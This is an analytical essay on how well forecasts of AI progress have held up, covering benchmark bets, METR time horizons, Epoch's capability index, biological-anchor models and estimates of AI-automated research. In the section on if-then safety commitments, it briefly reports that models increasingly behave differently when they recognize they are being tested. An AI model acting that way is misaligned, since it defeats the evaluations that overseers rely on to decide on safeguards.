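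Christiano said in advance that a gold medal at the Olympiad might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. He thought it would be little evidence about whether extending trends works, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend and had attracted little investment. Yudkowsky stressed that they had settled on the Olympiad only after he had named several other events, such as the world economy doubling in four years, that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own.

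Some observers had given higher odds. One commenter put the chance at 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would put it above 16%. A play-money market on the question stood at 58% before one trader pushed it down to 40%, which suggests few people were trading.

Much of the discussion concerned problems that a specialised program could solve by brute calculation, such as geometry and inequalities. DeepMind's silver medal in 2024 partly fitted that expectation, but the gold-level results a year later came from general language models. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". A forecaster could therefore have given the outcome a high probability while expecting the wrong method.

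The gold also came in the last of the four years, and neither company's system solved the hardest problem. Christiano had estimated a 4% chance that an AI would solve it, and had said beforehand that a gold without it would change his mind less.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tests whether a program can resist images deliberately altered to fool it. The tournament's participants were much too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.60 million among specialists and 0.32 million among superforecasters.

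In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years later. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. People repeat these two forecasts because they failed, so we can't use them to judge how often AI researchers promise too much. The recent forecasts have a different bias, since most cover a few years of unusually fast progress.

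### New methods or more scale

No study appears to have tested whether forecasters make larger errors about new methods than about scale, but their worst misses suggest they do. Minerva's gain came mainly from better training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which held the MMLU record in June 2022, used about as much compute as its predecessor but balanced model size and data better. The Olympiad results also depended on new training techniques.

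But the second MMLU result that Hypermind's forecasters got wrong was GPT-4's, and Steinhardt attributes that gain mainly to scaling up. Some readers of the tournament's results also thought its forecasts for compute in 2030 were far too low. The participants may therefore have underestimated how much companies would spend as well as what they would invent. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was also wrong, and progress in chess owed a great deal to faster hardware. A proper comparison of how predictable the two kinds of progress are would need many forecasts and a way to estimate how much of each result came from new methods and how much from scale.

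### Expecting the next task to resemble the last

Forecasters often make the mistake of assuming that AI will next learn tasks similar to those it can already do. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI, takes as its main example an influential 2013 study of automation by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. They wrote that computers depend on a programmer's ability to write rules for every situation, and so would do best at tasks that could be specified precisely and whose success could be measured. This described the software of the time well. Deep learning then made it possible to train networks to do tasks that nobody could write rules for, such as recognising a face or summarising an article.

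Frey and Osborne were partly right, but for a different reason from the one they gave. Reasoning models learn most easily from answers that a program can check.

Economists then made the same mistake with the next kind of AI. Between 2012 and 2019, the leading systems learned to predict labels from examples, and a popular book described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Soon afterwards, the most prominent systems were generating text and images. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table leaves out question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities people talked about most by 2025.

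Erdil accepts that extending a trend is often the better method for tasks AI can already do to some degree. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to reason from the human brain, which proves that some algorithm can do them. He estimates that developers have already used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP of computation, and sets a generous limit of 10⁴⁵ FLOP on what evolution could have used. He assumes that the total needed to find algorithms as good as the brain's is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude between the two. A thousandfold increase in the total developers have used by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, giving a 16% to 20% chance of finding such algorithms by then. Erdil about halves this, to 10%, because the model may be wrong. The method gives a probability even when there is no trend to extend, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption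 that every order of magnitude is equally likely.

### Can specialists pick the idea that will work?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well researchers could predict which of two competing ideas had performed better. Both ideas in a pair came from the same published paper, which made the comparison reasonably fair. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them. The predictor saw a description of each idea but not its results.

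Twenty-five specialists in language processing judged 45 pairs, with five people judging each pair on a topic they knew. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs, no better than a coin toss. Counting only the best specialist on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but those specialists were picked using the same answers that were scored. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could look up related papers scored 64.4%.

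The test had only 45 pairs, and the 95% interval for the specialists' score runs from about 35% to 63%, so they may have had a little skill. They spent only nine minutes on each judgement, so their score is weak evidence of how well someone who has worked on one idea for a year would do. Individual specialists agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which is only slight evidence of a shared opinion. Each person's vote helps to form the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time.

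Strong agreement wouldn't guarantee accuracy either. Companies often test two versions of a web page on real visitors to see which does better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of such tests tried to pick the winners and were right 48.5% of the time. They agreed so closely that their picks together provided about as much information as those of two independent people.

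The trained version of GPT-4.1 scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, while models without this training did no better than chance. A harder test used 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. The system was right in 21 of them, or 63.6%, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on pairs from public leaderboards, and it scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. In their main test, the training and test ideas came from the same years, which makes the task easier than predicting future research.

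A forecaster can pick the better of two ideas without knowing how much better it is. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict the new score after each of 288 changes to small machine-learning programs. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results (an R² of 0.49). All five models underestimated large shifts in the score. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations on average.

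Even an unbiased forecaster will tend to underestimate the biggest advances, which are also the ones people later cite as failures of forecasting. A forecaster who knows only some of what determines a result should make cautious predictions, and the largest results will usually exceed them. If the predictions are right on average, their slope against the actual results equals R², which would be 0.49 here. Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61, so its predictions were, if anything, too bold.

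Researchers don't have to choose an idea in advance if they can try several. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 human experts and 20 models eight research tasks. Each participant designed a series of experiments, learning from the results along the way, while a separate AI wrote the code. To reach the same score, the best human attempt used 2.3 times as much compute as Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback, and each run had only 40 hours on one chip. Success at this kind of search helps with a large advance only if the results of small experiments lead researchers toward it.

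### Why small tests mislead

Small experiments can rank methods in the wrong order. Suppose a new method's compute efficiency relative to an old one grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's did relative to the LSTM. Suppose also that at 10²⁴ FLOP the new method needs only a tenth as much compute as the old one to do equally well. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, where a university group might test it, it would need about 46 times as much compute as the old one, so the group would reasonably drop it.

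This did not happen to the Transformer because it was already ahead at small sizes. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage was about 77-fold with the compute available in 2017.

Rankings can also change over a much smaller range of model sizes. When text is scarce, developers train on the same text several times. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares different numbers of repetitions on text derived from Wikipedia. A model with 35 million parameters had a lower loss after 36 repetitions than after 24. With 80 million parameters, the loss was lower after 24 repetitions, by 0.139, which is a large difference. A researcher who relied on results from the smaller model would have chosen the wrong number of repetitions for a model little more than twice its size.

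*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that small models are unusually hard to tune, so one method can outperform another because of its settings. Small errors also grow when researchers extend a fitted curve. The paper still presents small experiments as promising, provided that researchers use them to check each assumption about how a model scales. Developers can't test every candidate at full size instead, because they already spend more on experiments than on the final training run.

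### What outsiders cannot see

Some of the relevant evidence is secret. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but OpenAI did not release it until March 2023. Most of the tournament's final forecasts date from around October 2022, so participants were forecasting MMLU scores when a model that would set a new record already existed. One participant later wrote that he skipped that question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

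Prediction markets normally become more accurate when people with private information trade on it. A commenter on Steinhardt's review wanted insiders to do this, but another replied that people who had promised OpenAI secrecy were not free to reveal its results by trading. Outsiders' forecasts therefore tend to lag behind what the companies know.

A seven-month delay matters far more to a forecast for next year than to one for 2040. Secrecy about methods does more lasting harm to forecasts. If a company announces a score without explaining its method, outsiders can't tell whether rivals will match it by spending more, or whether the same technique will work on other tasks. Employees of other AI companies have the same problem.

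### Precursors in hindsight

One could reasonably reply that every breakthrough had visible precursors and that the forecasters weren't reading the right papers. AlexNet used a decades-old design, and most of AlphaGo's method had been published ten months before its first match against a professional.

Hindsight makes a breakthrough's precursors look more informative than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an episode ended judge that ending more likely, and the facts that pointed towards it more relevant, than people who read the same account without the ending. Methods that later disappointed, such as capsule networks, also had promising early results.

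The MATH forecasts allow a fairer check because the forecasters had access to the main precursor. The paper that introduced the benchmark had shown that extra mathematical training helped, an approach Minerva later took much further. The paper had also reported discouraging results for larger models and written-out steps. Dozens of forecasters with money at stake still expected a score of 12.7%.

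Precursors were more useful a year later, when researchers had already tested Minerva on the same problems. In July 2022, Steinhardt listed the improvements he expected on MATH and estimated how much each might add. Most of them happened, and he later judged his reasoning good but not great. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Another substantial part of the gain probably came from training GPT-4 on its own step-by-step solutions, which OpenAI's researchers had done only to tidy the format of the answers.

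## What do unforeseen algorithms do to forecasts that extend a trend?

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that simply extended each trend. The rule doesn't include any guess about future inventions, and it may not need one, because a trend that runs over many years already includes the effects of breakthroughs in those years. If discoveries keep arriving at the same rate and with similar effects, the extended line will be about right even though nobody can name the next discovery.

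Suppose a capability score rose by 100 points in ten years, and two breakthroughs accounted for 20 of those points. Extending the trend for five years adds 50 points, which already include 10 for the one breakthrough expected at the past rate. A forecaster who adds another 10 points for that breakthrough counts it twice.

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes a case where extending a trend seems to have worked. Developers had recently moved much of their effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which made progress somewhat bumpy. Yet the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, a well-known measure, kept rising surprisingly smoothly. The essay suggests that new approaches tend to average out, as they do in other industries, but adds that methods could change more than they have recently.

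The argument is weaker when a trend contains only a few breakthroughs. In the example above, there is one breakthrough every five years on average, but if breakthroughs arrive at random, there is a 37% chance of none in five years and a 26% chance of two or more. The score could easily rise by 40 points or by 60. Extending a trend also fails if the rate of breakthroughs has changed, or if the trend doesn't measure what people want to predict. For example, a steady rise in programming scores is poor evidence about when a robot will be able to clean an unfamiliar kitchen.

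### From five hours to a month

The measure that Redwood Research found so smooth comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people take to complete each one. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. H is measured in the time a person takes, not the time the AI takes.

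METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A horizon of one work month, about 167 hours, is 31 times as long, so reaching it takes about five doublings. The forecast date for reaching it depends on how far back the fitted line goes.

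| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

These dates are 17 months apart, although they come from the same measurements. To choose between them, a forecaster has to decide whether the faster growth since 2024 will last. At first, it was unclear whether growth had sped up at all. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported METR's original suggestion of a faster pace in 2024.

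The table also predates a March 2026 correction in which METR lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would add about a third of a doubling to the growth needed, delaying the three dates by one to two months. Later models have moved the dates earlier. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, shows the best horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026 and a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. From that starting point, the month-long horizon would arrive in June 2027, three months sooner than the 131-day line implied. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can use them to check closely whether the trend has continued.

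Even if a reading of 167 hours were accurate, the model would still fail half the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are tidier than most people's jobs. When the longest horizon in METR's table was about five hours, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, a tenfold difference, or 3.3 doublings. At METR's three rates, someone who needs the higher reliability would have to wait 10 to 21 months longer.

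### The bend of 2024

A broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows a similar change of pace. Epoch AI maintains the index, a capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

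Someone who extended the old trend in April 2024 would have expected a gain of 16 points over the next two years. At the new rate, the gain was about 30 points. That 14-point shortfall is more than two-thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

A forecaster who waited a few months would have done better. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the leading models available at the start of September 2024 and found that it only slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible, because it fell just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Every model that raised the best score after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

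Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the new method explains the bend by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The eight included a single straight line, several accelerating curves, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for conventional models. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the capabilities of later models, mainly over the next six months.

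The pair of lines fitted best overall on the capabilities index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as conventional models. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, in which models have five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Developers may not have trained their models for that kind of work. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

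In an update using data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and conventional ones by 6. When OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, it scored 142.7, while the trend line for conventional models had reached 134.3. This 8.4-point gap was more than a year's growth at the conventional rate, and it widened afterwards because reasoning models improved faster. Extending the conventional line to GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives about 138, nearly 12 points below GPT-5's score.

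But the timing doesn't quite fit, because the estimated break came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. In Epoch AI's scores, conventional models gained only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the next 11 months or less, up to GPT-4.5. Some of the later conventional models may have learned from the output of reasoning models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in June 2024.

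GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so measurement error may explain part of the slow first year. Even so, the acceleration probably began before o1, when something else started to improve. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers changed several things within a few months, including how much reinforcement learning they used in post-training and how much compute models spent on each answer. Reasoning models seem to explain the jump and much of the faster growth that followed.

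It is also unclear how general the acceleration was. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. A forecaster interested in other kinds of work can't assume that progress there accelerated too, and for many kinds nobody has measured a trend.

The newer trend may already have changed again. Epoch AI fitted it to record-setting models up to June 2026 and projected a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Globaia gives the best score in November as 174, from Claude Fable 5.2, which is at the top of that range. The projection and the November score come from different editions of the index, and GPT-4 scores 122 in one and 126 in the other, so part of the gap may come from recalculation. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the pace two to three months after it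 began, but their method also produced many false alarms.

### Forecasts built on the brain

Other forecasts start from the compute needed to reach a particular goal and reduce that amount to account for new algorithms. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made the best-known forecast of this kind in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. For each later year, she lowered that figure to account for better algorithms and compared it with the compute that a large project could afford, given cheaper chips and rising budgets.

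Nobody knew the compute requirement, so Cotra took reference points from biology. These ranged from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, around 10²⁴ FLOP, to that of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, around 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Her median date was around 2050.

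The forecast represented new algorithms as a smooth decline in the requirement, which halved every two to three years. At a halving time of 2.5 years, the requirement falls 256-fold in two decades. At the 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models, it would fall about 400-million-fold. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, since researchers can't test efficiency at a task that no method can yet do. But the results differ by about six orders of magnitude, which shows how much a forecast can depend on the assumed rate of invention.

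The choice of biological reference point matters even more, because the lowest and highest are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Even if training compute grew fivefold and algorithms improved threefold each year, effective compute would take more than 14 years to grow that much. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that a system able to automate research would be enough, and that it might need less training than she had assumed.

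Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that one can't infer what a machine needs from the resources a brain uses without knowing how the machine will work. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from methods unlike those of 2020, so he thought Cotra had carefully estimated the computing power needed for a system nobody would build. He also recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with the brain in 1988 and expected a supercomputer to match it by about 2010.

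Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was more useful for setting a bound than for picking a year. If the methods of 2020 would eventually work with enough compute, an unforeseen algorithm can only bring the date forward. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's claim that the calculation is worthless, but someone who thinks the known methods lack an essential ingredient has no reason to accept the bound. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against the median date, because we can't learn how efficient an undiscovered method will be by measuring brains, however carefully.

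### The AI Futures model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. The group's current model combines compute and better software into a single quantity, effective compute, and estimates how much of it various milestones require. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, software improves continuously as research effort accumulates, and AI systems add to that effort as they become more capable. The model therefore treats a new method mainly as part of the general rate of progress.

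The group originally used METR's time horizon to set the compute needed for an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last, and this assumption can change the forecast date a great deal.

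They prefer instead to estimate how many times as fast AI already makes programmers, subtract 1, and extend the growth of the remainder. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the remaining 0.5 doubles every six months, AI will make them five times as fast after 18 months. This method doesn't require choosing a horizon, but it still extends a trend.

The group's dates have moved back and forth. In December 2025 it delayed them by about three years, The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April 2026 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for an Automated Coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) list several reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, including that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the horizon he thought an Automated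 Coder would need from three years to one. The horizon here is the stricter 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five.

They don't say which change moved the April date more, but a simple extrapolation suggests it was the shorter doubling time. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour and a work year has 2,000 hours, three work years are 12.6 doublings away, which takes 69 months at the old rate. Cutting the doubling time saves 19 months, and lowering the target to one work year saves only 6 more. Kokotajlo's median moved by about 18 months, less than the total of 25, because his model doesn't simply extend a straight line.

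The assumption that has most influenced the forecast over its history is how much AI speeds up AI research. The group said it delayed its forecast by three years mostly because it expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. In November 2026, METR published evidence from inside Anthropic that suggested a larger speedup. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

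The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of them expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

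The forecast changed because the group revised its estimate of how fast improvements of every kind arrive, and its model magnifies such revisions. No one had announced a new algorithm that would account for the change. According to Globaia, 2027 would bring two years of progress at the old rate if the doubled pace simply held. In the group's model, 2027 brings four or five years of such progress because each gain speeds up the next.

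METR's estimate is a weak basis for such a large revision. It ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and notes that small differences in acceleration can change the dates dramatically.

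### Adding a chance of discovery

A forecaster can also leave the trend as it is and add a separate chance that someone discovers a shortcut. Let F(t) be the probability, from the trend alone, of reaching a goal within t years. Let h be the hazard rate, the yearly rate at which a discovery that would achieve the goal by itself might arrive. If the two routes are independent, the goal remains out of reach only if both fail:

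P(t) = 1 − (1 − F(t)) · e^(−ht)

The factor e^(−ht) is the chance that no such discovery arrives in t years. If the trend gives a 20% chance of success within three years, a hazard rate of 0.02 raises that chance only to 25%, but a rate of 0.10 raises it to 41% and a rate of 0.30 to 67%.

The rate h should include only discoveries that the trend leaves out, because the forecaster would count any others twice. It should also be much lower than the rate of all major advances, since most of them would not achieve the goal being forecast. The earlier illustration of three major advances in 13 years gave a rate of 0.23 a year. If one advance in ten would be enough for the goal, h is 0.023 and the three-year forecast is again about 25%. Using the 95% interval for the 0.23 rate gives a forecast between 21% and 35%, and this range doesn't include any uncertainty about the one-in-ten assumption.

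When the rate h is uncertain, the forecaster should average the resulting probabilities, not the rates. If rates of 0.02 and 0.30 are equally plausible, the average forecast is 46%. Putting the average rate of 0.16 into the formula gives 50%, which is slightly too high because each increase in h adds less to the probability than the one before.

This formula can only raise the forecast, because it treats every discovery as a shortcut. But the goal may instead require a method that nobody has found, and then extending the trend is not enough. If success needs both the progress that the trend predicts and an independent discovery, the probability is

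P(t) = F(t) · (1 − e^(−ht))

The same hazard rates then have a very different effect.

| Hazard rate per year | Forecast if the discovery is a shortcut | Forecast if the discovery is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 67% | 12% |

At a rate of 0.10, the answer is eight times as high in one case as in the other. Someone unsure which case applies can weight each by its probability. A 30% chance that the discovery is necessary and a 70% chance that the trend is enough without it, with no chance of a shortcut, lowers the original 20% to 16%. Much of the disagreement between optimistic and sceptical forecasters is therefore about whether present methods lack something essential, and fitting past scores more carefully won't resolve it.

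### Planning without a date

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that before 2030 AI progress could slow or stop, continue at its present pace, or accelerate dramatically. They make no specific policy recommendations but describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

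Plans depend less on dates if they specify in advance what will happen when a model reaches a certain level of ability. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw highlights these "if-then" commitments, along with capability thresholds and tests to detect when a model crosses one. For example, a company might promise to add extra safeguards before releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out this ability. Such a commitment applies whether the ability came from a larger training run or a new algorithm.

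Such a commitment works only if the tests detect the ability, and according to the report, models increasingly behave differently when they recognize a test. The safeguards also have to be ready in time. Suppose they take a year to build and a trend puts the dangerous ability three years away. A government that relies on the trend might wait two years before starting. If a shortcut has a hazard rate of 0.10 a year, the chance that it arrives before the safeguards are ready is then 26%, compared with 10% if work starts at once.

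## Will new algorithms keep arriving at the past rate?

Extending a trend and setting a hazard rate both assume that discoveries will keep arriving about as fast as before. The rate depends on how many researchers are looking, how much compute they have for experiments, and how hard the remaining ideas are to find. AI companies have recently started using AI to do some research, which could change the rate.

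### What discovery depends on

The standard equation for producing ideas comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = k · R^p · A^(1−q)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given level of performance halves, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. R is research effort, which combines people's work with the compute they use for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent p measures how much extra effort helps. If p is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of improvement, but p is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent q measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If q is 0, constant effort produces the same percentage gain every year, and if q is above 0, each further gain of the same percentage takes more effort.

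Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress has taken ever more research effort in industries from farming to semiconductors. AI companies have so far kept increasing their effort. Their staff grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

When effort R grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency A settles at p/q times that rate, so faster progress lasts only if effort keeps growing faster too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, which makes p/q equal to 1. Suppose for illustration that p and q are each 1. If effort stopped growing, efficiency would rise 6.5-fold over the next five years instead of 243-fold. If effort suddenly doubled and then went on tripling every year, the pace of progress would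 double at first, but a year later it would be only 1.2 times the old pace.

### How much compute past discoveries took

If experiments limit the pace of discovery, forecasters can partly predict algorithmic progress from budgets. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked for evidence in 36 pre-training improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, he added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced it. Excluding improvements that needed almost no compute, the total per improvement grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). The computation chips provided per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

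Yet about half of the 36 needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half would also have been possible under a limit of eight modern chips. The experiments in the Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 three years later. More compute might have brought forward the Chinchilla correction, which took many compute-intensive runs, but it is hard to see how it would have produced the Transformer sooner.

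Barnett warns that his totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the discoveries used more compute than he counts. But researchers with more chips tend to use them whether or not a discovery requires it. His data show that compute and discovery grew together, not that a lack of compute held discovery back. The data also exclude post-training, and therefore the methods behind reasoning models.

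### If experiments are the bottleneck

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models AI progress when compute is the limit. In the model, an AI system's time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress follows the idea-production equation with experimental compute as the only form of effort. Slower growth in compute then slows progress in two ways, because developers train on less compute and run fewer of the experiments that lead to better methods. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, and that halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons.

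They checked one part of the model within two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The trend was similar in both families, though it flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. If the flattening at the top is real, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

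The crucial assumption is that progress is limited by a shortage of experiments rather than labour. Whitfill and colleagues adopted it partly to keep the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more compute. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since they estimate that halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But they assumed that staff grows 1.6-fold a year, and a company can add AI workers much faster than that.

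Some evidence also suggests that people are a bottleneck. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an Anthropic study found that AI agents at the company spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Without that wait, an agent could do far more work, although some of that work would then have to wait for chips.

If the model is roughly right, the slowdown in compute growth described earlier, from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, would halve the growth of time horizons. Forecasters could predict that effect too, but not which methods the remaining experiments would produce.

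### Measuring research done by AI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI now does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, ranging from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where AI works entirely alone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude reached level 4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and no area had reached level 5.

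Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The index also measures only who does the work, not how fast the research advances. Handing a quarter of the tasks to AI does little to speed up research if those tasks weren't slowing it down.

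Other published figures measure volume. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from a stock-market filing that the company's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Both figures show a large change in how people work, but neither measures how much faster research is progressing.

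Employees' own estimates are also hard to use. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

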